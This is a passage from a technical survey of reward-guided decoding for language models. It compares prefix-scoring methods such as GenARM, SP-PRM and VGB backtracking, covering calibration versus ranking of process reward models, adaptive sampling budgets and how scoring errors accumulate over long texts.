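One way to guarantee the equation is to build the scorer from a second language model. Let m be any language model and define Ŵ(s) = m(s)/p(s), the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the prefix. The score of each token is then β times the logarithm of m(v | s)/p(v | s). The base model's average of Ŵ over the next token is

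Σ p(v | s) · m(sv)/p(sv) = m(s)/p(s) · Σ m(v | s) = m(s)/p(s),

because m's next-token probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why values learned implicitly, through such a form, had seemed to guide token choice better than values learned by regression. They add that implicit values may be harder to learn.

The equation holds for every m, even an untrained one, and the steered model then generates text as m would. The quality of that text therefore depends entirely on m. Consistency also requires using the ratio exactly as defined. If a developer doubles the scores to steer more strongly, or uses the ratio of two small models to guide a large one, the terms generally no longer cancel.

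### Token scores that are log-probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, use a closely related scorer, which they call an autoregressive reward model. It is a language model m, and the reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that m gives to its tokens. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses. The decoder then chooses the next token with probability proportional to

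p(v | s) · m(v | s)^(1/β).

This form fixes the scores of prefixes without any training labels for them. An ordinary reward model can divide its score among the tokens in any way that gives the right total, but m's next-token probabilities must sum to one after every prefix. Xu and colleagues prove that every reward, once a constant is added for each prompt, equals the logarithm of exactly one probability distribution over responses. The rewards of all finished responses therefore determine the score of every token.

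GenARM's score, however, is a log-probability rather than a log-ratio to the base model, so the cancellation above does not apply. Its prefix scores satisfy a different equation, m(s) = Σ m(sv), which weights all next tokens v equally. They are soft values for a base model that gives every next token the same probability.

In the two-opening example, if m represents the four rewards perfectly, each response's probability under m is proportional to exp(reward), which gives opening A a probability of 0.578 and opening B 0.422. At β = 0.25, GenARM's decoder raises both probabilities to the fourth power and starts with A 78% of the time. The target for the same rewards starts with A only 64% of the time. GenARM overrates A because m gives A's two endings equal weight apart from their rewards, while the base model writes the good ending only one time in ten.

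Xu and colleagues derive their decoder from the target distribution, which has a single rescaling constant for the whole response, but they then rescale at every token, following earlier methods for combining language models. The decoder could still reach any target if m were proportional to the ratio of the steered probability to the base probability, raised to the power β. But the training loss leads to a different m that doesn't involve the base model.

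That independence lets one scorer guide many base models. In *GenARM*, a scorer with 7 billion parameters steered a base model with 70 billion. On the AlpacaEval 2 instructions, it closed more than 70% of the gap in win rate between that model and a version retrained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The comparison with ARGS is more directly relevant to prefix scores, because both methods used the same kind of preference data and scorers of about the same size. On 300 HH prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response in 65% of cases and that of ARGS in 26%. Against DPO, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. Writing 128 tokens took about seven seconds with either GenARM or ARGS. On the longer AlpacaEval 2 responses, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual score weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues had to reduce the weight to 0.4. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how many candidate tokens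 they consider, but the results suggest that tying token scores together with an equation helps in practice, even when it is not the equation the target requires.

### Ranking prefixes like their full responses

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) define score consistency in *From Outcomes to Processes*. A reward model r has this property if, whenever r(y₁) ≥ r(y₂) for two full responses to the same prompt, the first t tokens of y₁ score at least as high as the first t tokens of y₂, for every t. Their Theorem 1 states that a decoder guided by such a model reaches the response with the highest reward, whether it chooses tokens, blocks or sentences. This follows because every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix of the same length, so a decoder that always takes the highest score produces the best response.

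The four rewards in the two-opening example are 1.0 and 0 after A, and 0.4 and 0.2 after B. Since 1.0 is more than 0.4, A must score at least as high as B. Since 0.2 is more than 0, B must score at least as high as A. The two openings therefore have to tie, and the decoder has no basis for choosing A. The proof overlooks that "at least as high" allows other prefixes to tie with the best response's prefix. Requiring a strictly higher score wouldn't help, because no scorer could then satisfy the definition in this example.

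In general, score consistency allows one prefix to outscore another of the same length only if its worst completion beats the other's best. A language model can finish almost any prefix well or badly, so a perfectly score-consistent scorer would give nearly all prefixes the same score. In the example, the exact average, soft and best reachable values each score A and B differently (except the soft value at one particular β), so even a perfect forecaster of these values would violate the condition.

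Xie and colleagues used pairs of HH responses to measure how far existing reward models are from meeting the condition. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and counted how often the model scored the preferred response's prefix higher. The rate was 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, compared with 50% for guessing. A ceiling much lower than the 100% they treat as ideal is more realistic, because a good response can begin badly and the ARGS reward model matched human preferences on only about 75% of whole HH pairs.

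SP-PRM, the method of Xie and colleagues, starts from the same labels as PARGS, in which each prefix takes the label of its full response. Xie and colleagues found that these labels often conflict with judgments of the prefixes themselves. The labels matched the judgments of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human judges, on fewer than 45% of pairs of 5-token prefixes and fewer than 65% of pairs of 50-token prefixes. Ordinary reward models matched the same judgments more than 65% of the time at every length.

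To reconcile the two, they add a condition called preference consistency. They score both prefixes with a reference reward model trained on full responses. If the prefix labelled the winner does not score higher, they drop the pair. Otherwise they weight the pair by 1/H, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the preference implied by the gap between the two scores. The weight is about 1.4 for a tiny gap, 2.7 for a gap of two points and 11 for a gap of four, so training concentrates on pairs where the reference model's scores strongly support the label. This removes many misleading labels, but it relies on the reference model's scores for prefixes, which that model's training never constrained.

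The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the steered response to an HH prompt to be at least as good as the base model's. "Original" is an ordinary reward model, and "labels only" is a scorer trained on inherited labels without the reference model. The base models are Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. One beam search chooses single tokens, and the other chooses longer chunks.

| Decoder | 3B: original | 3B: labels only | 3B: SP-PRM | 8B: original | 8B: labels only | 8B: SP-PRM |
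|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.3% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| Token beam search | 61.7% | 56.0% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Chunk beam search | 68.0% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| CARDS | 62.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7% | 67.0% | 77.7% | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

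SP-PRM beats the original reward model in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but training for score consistency alone does worse than the original in eleven of twelve. The improvement therefore comes from the reference model's filter and weights, which work by overriding score consistency wherever the two conflict.

Better prefix scores may not be the main cause either. Best-of-N scores only finished responses, yet SP-PRM raised its results by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the four decoders that score prefixes. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, with a one-billion-parameter base model, SP-PRM raised the accuracy of best-of-8 from 50.5% to 61%, a larger gain than for any decoder that scores prefixes. ARGS improved from 45.5% to 52.5%, still below the 54% the model reached without steering.

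Xie and colleagues measured score consistency again after training with a method designed to enforce it. The rate was above 55% at 5 tokens for every model. For the largest model it was 64.7% at 50 tokens, so more than a third of the pairs still violated the condition.

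## Calibration and ranking

Calibration compares scores with what happens when a model finishes the text, whereas consistency compares scores with one another. A scorer is calibrated if about 70% of the prefixes it scores 0.7 end in a good response, and likewise for every other score. If rewards can fall between 0 and 1, the completions of those prefixes should have an average reward of 0.7.

A scorer is calibrated if each score equals the average value of all the prefixes that receive it. Accuracy on each prefix is stricter, since it requires every score to equal that prefix's own average value. A scorer discriminates well if prefixes that end well tend to score higher than prefixes that end badly. Ranking is the order a scorer gives to the prefixes a decoder must choose between. A scorer that is accurate on every prefix also ranks and discriminates well, but a calibrated scorer may do neither.

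### Calibrated and useless

In the two-opening example, a scorer that gives both openings 0.2, the overall mean reward, is perfectly calibrated, but a decoder can't use its scores to choose between them. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any predictor that always outputs the overall success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of miscalibration, sorts predictions into bins by score and averages the gap between score and success rate across the bins. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that a constant prediction can reduce this error to zero.

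A calibrated scorer can rank two candidates in the wrong order. Suppose one problem has two possible next steps, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another problem has two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0. All four steps are equally common. The scorer gives 0.3 to the 0.6 step in the first problem and the 0 step in the second, and it gives 0.5 to the other two. The scorer is calibrated because each score equals the average success probability of the two steps that receive it. But in the first problem, a greedy decoder picks the 0.4 step because it has the higher score.

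The Brier score, the mean squared difference between a prediction and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), measures more than calibration. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a standard way to split it:

Brier score = mean of (score − success rate at that score)² + mean of (success rate × (1 − success rate)).

The first term is miscalibration, and the second is small when the scores separate likely successes from likely failures. Suppose opening A leads to a right answer 10% of the time and opening B 30% of the time.

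| Scores for A and B | Miscalibration | Second term | Brier score | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | B |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | A tie |
| 0.01 and 0.09 | 0.026 | 0.150 | 0.176 | B |

The squared exact scores in the last row have the worst Brier score of the three. A greedy decoder that uses them still picks the better opening every time, which it does not do with the constant score.

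### When the numbers matter

Squaring scores between 0 and 1 does not change their order, so greedy choice and beam search still produce the same text. Park and colleagues therefore say that ranking candidates does not require calibration.

Sampling depends on the scores' values as well as their order. FUDGE multiplies the base model's probabilities by the score itself, and it starts with A 25% of the time with the exact scores and 10% with the squared ones. Controlled decoding multiplies by exp(score/β) instead, and squaring makes it start with A more often. At β = 0.25, it does so 31% of the time with the exact scores and 42% with the squared ones, because squaring shrinks the difference between the two scores from 0.2 to 0.08.

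Squaring the scores also changes which prefixes a stopping rule abandons. If a decoder abandons every prefix that scores below 0.2, it will now abandon one with a 40% chance of success, because the squared score is 0.16. Best-first search has a similar problem when it compares unfinished texts with finished ones. A prefix worth 0.6 drops to 0.36 and ranks below a finished response worth 0.4, unless the finished response's reward is squared too.

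Budgets are the most direct use of the numbers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

If each attempt from a prefix has a 0.3 chance of success, 13 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Using the squared score of 0.09 instead raises the number to 49, which wastes computation. Overestimates do more harm, because they lead to too few attempts. If a prefix with a real chance of 0.1 scores 0.5, the calculation gives 7 attempts, which have only a 52% chance of producing at least one success. Reaching 99% would take 44.

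### Rank correlation in greedy search

Research on puzzles and route finding gives some evidence of how much ranking matters. *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) studies greedy best-first search, which always extends the point with the lowest estimated distance to the goal and ignores the distance already covered. Best-first search over text works the same way when the whole reward comes at the end.

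One of their examples is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 12 disks and four pegs, one heuristic counted the moves needed for the eight largest disks. Another added the moves needed for the four smallest, which made it a closer estimate of the true distance. The closer estimate reduced the number of extensions from 4.6 million to 2.2 million for A\*, but increased it from 771 to 36,023 for greedy search. The small disks often have to leave the target peg again so that a large one can move, and the closer estimate kept leading greedy search to positions where the small disks were in place and the large ones were not.

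Wilt (2014), in *Steps Towards a Science of Heuristic Search*, attributes the difference to how each method uses its estimates. A\* uses them to prove that some points are far from the goal and can be explored later, while greedy search uses them to find points near it.

Across ten puzzles and navigation problems, the heuristic's average error did not predict whether greedy search would do well. The error was 33% on a sliding-tile puzzle where greedy search worked, and 29% on a version with unequal move costs where it did worse than weighted A\*. Wilt and Ruml had more success with Kendall's τ between the heuristic and the true number of steps to the goal. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Greedy search worked on all six problems where τ was at least 0.42 and failed on all four where it was at most 0.38. If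 there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order.

Wilt and Ruml chose the 0.4 threshold after seeing these results, so the exact value may not apply to other problems. But when they compared 17 heuristics for the Towers of Hanoi, greedy search again did poorly below about 0.4 and needed less work as τ rose. One exception was a navigation problem where greedy search did well even though the heuristic's rank correlation with the number of steps was only 0.07. Its correlation with the remaining cost was 0.95, which suggests that a search can manage with either kind of ranking if that ranking is good enough.

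### Which prefixes a scorer has to rank

Wilt and Ruml's measure compares points from across the search because greedy best-first search keeps them all in one queue. Other decoding methods make fewer comparisons, so they tolerate more kinds of error.

| Method | What it compares | Change to the scores that has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | Extensions of one prefix | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prefix |
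| Beam search | Prefixes of the same length | Any increasing function, even a different one for each length |
| Best-first search | Everything in the queue, including finished responses | One increasing function applied to everything |
| Sampling by exp(score/β) | Extensions of one prefix | Adding the same number to every extension's score |
| Sampling by the score itself | Extensions of one prefix | Multiplying every extension's score by the same positive number |
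| Stopping rules and budgets | One score with a fixed scale | None |

Suppose a scorer adds 0.05 for every step already written. Greedy choice and beam search are unaffected, but best-first search favours whichever text is longest. If the scorer instead subtracts 0.05 per step, the search keeps going back to short openings.

Ranking prefixes by their chance of success can put them in the wrong order to extend, even when the chances are exact. A prefix with a 50% chance of success and 100 tokens left to write takes about 200 tokens per correct answer, while one with a 60% chance and 900 tokens left takes about 1,500. A search that needs one correct answer soon should extend the lower-scoring prefix. This parallels Wilt and Ruml's finding about the number of steps to the goal.

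Measures that pool many problems can hide a scorer's failure to rank the possible next steps within each problem, which is the ranking a decoder needs. One common measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, with ties counted as half. For example, an easy problem might have two possible next steps that succeed 100% and 80% of the time, and a hard problem might have two that succeed 20% and 0% of the time. A scorer that can tell the problems apart but not their steps gives 0.9 to both easy steps and 0.1 to both hard ones. It is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90, but it cannot help a decoder choose a step in either problem. Exact scores would identify the better step in both problems, yet they would raise the AUC only to 0.95.

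### How far process reward models overestimate

Developers often read a PRM's score as the chance that the solution will end correctly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature also uses "PRM" for models that score whether the latest step is correct. The two kinds of score can differ widely, because a small model may write a correct first step on an olympiad problem and still have almost no chance of solving it.

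Park and colleagues measured the chance of success directly. A language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, then eight new endings from every prefix of every solution. The share of a prefix's new endings that reached the right answer was the estimate of its chance of success. Eight endings give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.18 when the true chance is one half, but an average over many prefixes is much more precise.

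The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and six language models wrote the solutions. The two R1 models learned to reason from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from MATH500 and the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The table gives the ECE before and after the repair that Park and colleagues propose.

| Writer | MATH500: before | MATH500: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
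|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Overestimation made up 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues report that the problem is worse for weaker writers. That fits the MATH500 results, but on AIME the two R1 models had the largest errors and the weakest writer had the smallest. Perhaps a stronger model's wrong solutions look more convincing. After the repair, the error for Llama 3.2 1B is near zero, but this model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a constant score of zero would do about as well.

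### Quantile regression and adaptive budgets

Park and colleagues wanted to use the scores to set budgets, but even a calibrated score can be too optimistic for that. Suppose half of the prefixes scored 0.5 have a 95% chance of success and the other half have a 5% chance. The budget formula gives seven attempts for a target of 99%, but on average at least one of the seven succeeds only 65% of the time. To address this, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to output a second number that describes how certain the score is. Park and colleagues instead train the PRM to predict low, median and high quantiles of the success rate.

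For a quantile level τ (not Kendall's τ), the loss when the PRM predicts r and the measured success rate is m is

τ · (m − r) if m is higher than r, and (1 − τ) · (r − m) if m is lower.

At τ = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. The best prediction is then a value that the true rate falls below 10% of the time. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of the PRM with this loss on 500 training problems.

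Simpler alternatives to fine-tuning, such as temperature scaling, apply one correction curve to all scores. A single curve helped when a PRM was too optimistic about nearly everything, as with Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500, but usually failed on AIME. Fine-tuning can correct scores differently for each type of question or stage of the solution.

The next table shows accuracy on MATH500. The adaptive methods had a target of 99% and could use up to 64 attempts per problem. The last column gives the share of those attempts that the calibrated version used.

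| Writer | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
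| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

The original scores were so high that the adaptive method made about one attempt per problem. It gave every model the same budget, because the PRM's input includes the problem but not which model will solve it. With calibrated scores, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of best-of-64 while using a quarter to two thirds of the attempts. On AIME, the method with calibrated scores used 91% to 100% of the full budget, so it saved very little. Park and colleagues aim to avoid choosing one budget for both easy and hard problems, and do not claim that adaptive budgets beat every fixed budget.

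Park and colleagues used the calibrated scores only to set the number of attempts. They chose among the finished solutions with the original PRM, which already ranked them well. Results with another PRM, ReasonEval, show how separate calibration and ranking are. When R1-Llama wrote the solutions, selecting the best of 64 with ReasonEval lowered accuracy from 67% to 53%, while selecting with the Qwen PRM raised it to 82%. Yet *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) later reported nearly identical Brier scores for the two PRMs with R1-Llama on MATH500.

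### Two newer methods

Quantile regression can give contradictory answers, such as a 60% quantile below the 50% quantile. Ma and colleagues prevent this with conditional optimal transport, which learns to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. Their network takes the PRM's internal representation of a prefix and outputs a full quantile curve that cannot decrease. A developer can then choose any level of caution without retraining.

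With the Qwen PRM, this reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. However, the quantile regression was a simplified version that added one layer to an unchanged PRM. Park and colleagues report average reductions of about 40% and 83% for their fine-tuned version, but their starting scores were different. It is therefore unclear which method is better.

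Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate, at every moment of a robot's task, whether the robot will succeed. They prove that the prediction with the lowest expected Brier score is the average value, meaning the mean outcome if the robot keeps acting as it currently does. They train the predictor with temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the next one, much as CD-Q does, and moves only the last prediction towards the actual outcome.

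For a predictor that reads the robot model's internal features, this training improved the Brier score on new tasks in five of six settings but improved discrimination in only three. In one setting, the Brier score improved from 0.162 to 0.100 while the AUC worsened from 68% to 64%. Across all the methods and settings tested, however, better Brier scores tended to go with better discrimination. The learned values also helped with steering. When the robot sampled several actions and took the one with the highest predicted value, its success rate in a simulated benchmark rose by 15%.

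### One writer and one set of prefixes

A chance of success depends on who writes the rest. If a strong model would finish a prefix correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, no single score is right for both. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error:

score − chance with the new writer = (score − chance with the original writer) + (chance with the original writer − chance with the new writer).

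Better training can shrink the first bracket but does not affect the second. Qiao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with images. When the model that had produced the training labels also wrote the endings, the errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problems but were much larger on a held-out set of geometry problems. When a weaker two-billion-parameter model wrote the endings, the scores were too high on average.

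One remedy combines the scores of several process reward models (PRMs), giving more weight to lower scores. The combined score cannot fall below the lowest one, so if all the PRMs learned from the same strong writer and overestimate a weak writer by the same amount, the weighting does not correct the error. New endings from the weak writer would address it more directly.

Steering also changes the writer, so a score calibrated for unsteered text can be far too low once steering continues to the end.

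Changing the problems can harm calibration as much as changing the writer. Ma and colleagues learned their correction on MATH problems and applied it to AIME. With the PRM Math-Shepherd, the correction made the average Brier score 52% worse than that of the original scores. For R1-Qwen, the Brier score rose from 0.17 to 0.47, almost entirely because of overestimation.

Selecting the highest scores changes the set of prefixes too. Suppose half of all problems are easy, and every prefix on them succeeds and scores 0.9. On the hard problems, every prefix fails, but one in nine scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. The scorer is calibrated, since 90% of the prefixes that score 0.9 succeed. If a decoder draws 16 prefixes per problem and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep a prefix scored 0.9 on about 85% of the hard problems, so only 54% of the selected prefixes with that score succeed.

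### Calibration within groups

The scorer in that example is calibrated over all problems together but not over the easy or the hard ones separately. If it were calibrated within each problem, keeping the highest of several independent draws would not distort its scores. Calibrating it separately for each writer would likewise remove the error from changing writers. Park and colleagues' fine-tuning succeeded where a single correction curve failed, which also suggests that errors differ between groups of prefixes.

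For greedy choice, calibration matters within the set of possible extensions of one prefix. Suppose a scorer is calibrated within every such set, with each extension weighted by its base probability. The scores in a set then average to the prefix's own average value, so the highest score is at least that large. If the decoder chooses among the top-scoring extensions in proportion to their base probabilities, the expected reward never falls. Exact average values give a greedy decoder the same guarantee, but it does not ensure any improvement. For example, scoring both openings 0.2 meets the condition and gives an expected reward of 0.2, the same as unsteered text.

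Calibration among the extensions of a single prefix is hard to check, because each set of extensions needs its own trial endings. Developers can more easily calibrate scores within groups of prefixes that share a problem type, writer or number of steps. This can make budgets and stopping rules more reliable, but it can leave the extensions of one prefix in the wrong order, because they all fall in the same group. For a greedy decoder, a more useful test is to sample several next steps from the same prefix, write endings for each, and count how often the higher-scoring step in a pair has the higher success rate.

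## How small scoring errors grow along a text, and how revision limits them

A scorer can compare the possible next steps after a prefix almost correctly and still steer a long text badly. One-pass decoding never revises an earlier choice, so the scorer's errors at each step can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which scores that are all nearly right still lead to a bad finished text.

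### A small bias, repeated

The base model generates strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with equal probability. A string is acceptable if it contains no c. The target distribution is the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable strings, so a and b are equally likely at each position. The exact weight W(s) of a prefix s is the probability that the base model will complete it acceptably. This is zero if s contains a c and (2/3)ⁿ otherwise, where n is the number of letters left to generate. The learned weight Ŵ(s) is (1 + ε)W(s) if s ends in a, and W(s) otherwise.

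A one-pass sampler with these weights never writes *c*, and it chooses *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1 that is 52.4% instead of 50%. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance from the target. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

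| Length | Expected a's | Excess over half | Excess in standard deviations | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 238 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

The excess of a's grows in proportion to the length of the string, but random variation in the count grows only with the square root of the length. At 10,000 letters, counting the a's is almost always enough to tell which sampler wrote the string. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H for strings of length H, until it levels off.

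Every string is still acceptable, so the bias doesn't matter to a user who needs just one, but it does matter to a user who wants responses to occur as often as they would under the target distribution.

### A score that comes one step late

A late score can lower the reward itself. In the other example, the base model writes H random binary digits, the reward is the share of ones, and β is 1/H. Under the target distribution, each digit is a one with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. The scorer gives each prefix the exact weight for the prefix one digit shorter.

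Both possible next digits now get the same score, so the sampler writes ones only half the time, like the base model. The sampler gets 0.50 on the standard objective, while the target gets 0.62. This gap is the same at every length.

No weight in this example is wrong by more than a factor of 1.86. The soft value is β times the logarithm of the weight, so its error is at most 0.62/H. With H = 100 digits, errors of about 0.006 lower the objective by 0.12.

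A general bound has the same form. If every soft value is within ε of the exact one, one-pass sampling falls short of the best possible objective by at most 2Hε, where H is the length of the text. With a consistent scorer, the shortfall does not grow with length.

### The classical bound for greedy choice

Reinforcement learning has a similar result for decision problems with a payoff at every step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the worth of a payoff for each step of delay. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, suppose that every estimated value is within ε of the optimal value. They prove that greedy choice then loses at most

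2γε/(1 − γ).

The proof starts from the state where greedy choice loses the most, and L is that loss. The chosen action looked at least as good as the optimal one, and each state's estimated value is wrong by at most ε, so this choice loses at most 2γε. Later choices lose at most γL after discounting. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). When the estimates are for actions instead of states, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

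The bound is 198ε for γ = 0.99 and 1,998ε for γ = 0.999, so Singh and Yee present it as reassuring only when γ is not too close to 1. They also warn against making γ too small, because a policy that never reaches its goal may then appear to lose very little.

Steering a text usually involves no discount, and at γ = 1 the bound is infinite. A limit on length can replace the discount. Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. Suppose every unfinished text's score is within ε of the best value reachable from that text. One greedy choice can then lower the best reachable value by at most 2ε, so H choices can lower it by at most 2Hε.

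The loss can be that large. Suppose a text has 50 letters, each right or wrong. The reward starts at 1 and drops by 0.02 for each wrong letter. The scorer undervalues a prefix by 0.01 if its last letter is right and overvalues it by 0.01 if its last letter is wrong. The right and wrong letters then get the same score at every step, and a greedy decoder that always picks the wrong letter ends with a reward of 0.

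### VGB, a walk that can delete

In the delayed-score example, the scores contain enough information to find good strings. The score of a prefix reveals nothing about its last digit, but the scores one step later do. Rohatgi and colleagues use such later information in VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which can delete the last piece it wrote. VGB treats all prefixes as a tree and moves around it at random:

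1. Start with an empty response.
2. At the current prefix s, give each possible next piece v the number p(v | s) · Ŵ(sv), where p is the base model's probability. Give deletion of the last piece the number Ŵ(s). An empty response has nothing to delete, and at a finished response deletion is the only move.
3. With probability 1/2, stay where you are. Otherwise, pick a move at random in proportion to its number.
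4. After a fixed number of steps, return the current text if it is a finished response. If not, start again.

Staying put half the time matters only for the mathematical analysis. The walk generalizes one that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for turning approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform random solutions.

With exact weights, the numbers for all next pieces add up to W(s), which is also the number for deletion, so the walk is equally likely to lengthen or shorten an unfinished text. Errors in the scores upset this balance in a useful way. In the delayed-score example, when the walk moves, it deletes a final zero 65% of the time and a final one 41%. In the letter example with ε = 0.1, it deletes an a 51.2% of the time and a b 48.8%, which offsets the bias towards writing a.

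### Why exact final rewards restore the target

Suppose the walk is at each prefix s with probability proportional to p(s) times the sum of the numbers in step 2. It then moves from s to sv at a rate proportional to p(s) · p(v | s) · Ŵ(sv), and from sv back to s at a rate proportional to p(sv) · Ŵ(sv). These rates are equal because p(sv) = p(s) · p(v | s), so the probability of being at each prefix does not change from one step to the next.

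A finished response y has only one score, Ŵ(y), so in the long run the walk is at y with probability proportional to p(y) · Ŵ(y). If the decoder uses the exact weight exp(r(y)/β) for finished responses, they follow the target distribution. The scores of unfinished text don't affect the relative long-run frequencies of finished responses. They affect only how quickly the walk approaches those frequencies and how much time it spends on finished text.

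If the final weights also come from the faulty scorer, the long-run error still does not grow with the length of the text. In the letter example, only the last letter is biased, with a 52.4% chance of being an a. In the delayed-score example, the last digit is a coin flip and all the others follow the target.

"Exact" here means exact for the reward that defines the target. A learned reward model is exact in this sense if the developer defines the target by its output, whether or not people agree with that output.

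### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes exact weights for finished responses and requires every other weight to be within a factor 1 + ε of the exact one. For responses of H pieces, the number of steps is of the order of

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. After that many steps, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, its distribution is within δ of the target in total variation distance. A developer can make δ as small as desired for little extra cost, without improving the scorer.

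Since most runs end on unfinished text, getting one response takes about H runs, or on the order of H³ steps in total. Making the walk stay longer at finished responses reduces this to H². In the letter example, the base model writes an acceptable string of 100 letters about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so even H³ steps is far less work than writing full drafts until one is acceptable. Larger scoring errors sharply raise the bound on the number of steps. If the weights may be wrong by a factor of 2, the bound is multiplied by 16, and if they may be wrong by a factor of 10, it is multiplied by 10,000.

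Few trained scorers could meet an error limit that applies to every prefix. Theorem 4.2 requires only that the ratios Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes of each length drawn from the target distribution. The final weights also no longer need to be exact. Under these conditions, the walk takes on the order of H⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, and the algorithm returns the walk's position at a random time.

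The guarantee is also weaker. Except for a set of responses with total probability at most δ under the target, every response is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times rarer than it is under the target. With H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 11,600. The result rules out an exponential loss of good responses, but a good response could still be rare. If the developer can check whether finished responses are right or wrong, best-of-N over repeated runs can come close to the target's success rate, with N growing in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the powers of H.

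### Error measures that are not enough

The condition in Theorem 4.2 may look oddly specific, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that three more familiar measures of error cannot replace it.

One alternative is to average the ratios over the base model's prefixes, where developers usually collect training data, but this average can hide large errors on the prefixes that steering leads to. Suppose the target gives at least half its probability to a single string of 40 digits, with 20 zeros followed by a secret code of 20 digits. The scorer is exact for the first half and ignores the code in the second. The base model writes 20 zeros about once in a million attempts, so the scorer's average error is about one in a million. Yet the scores contain no information about the code, so a decoder that relies on them can do no better than guess it.

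A small absolute error in the weights isn't enough either. Suppose exactly one string of 40 digits is correct, and the scorer gives zero to every prefix in the first half. The true weights there are at most about one in a million, so the absolute error is tiny, but the search has to find the right first half by trial. A partial remedy exists when the error at every prefix is at most ε times the exact weight of the empty response. Adding that amount to every score then satisfies the condition in Theorem 4.2, with 2ε in place of ε, but the developer needs to know roughly how hard the prompt is for the base model.

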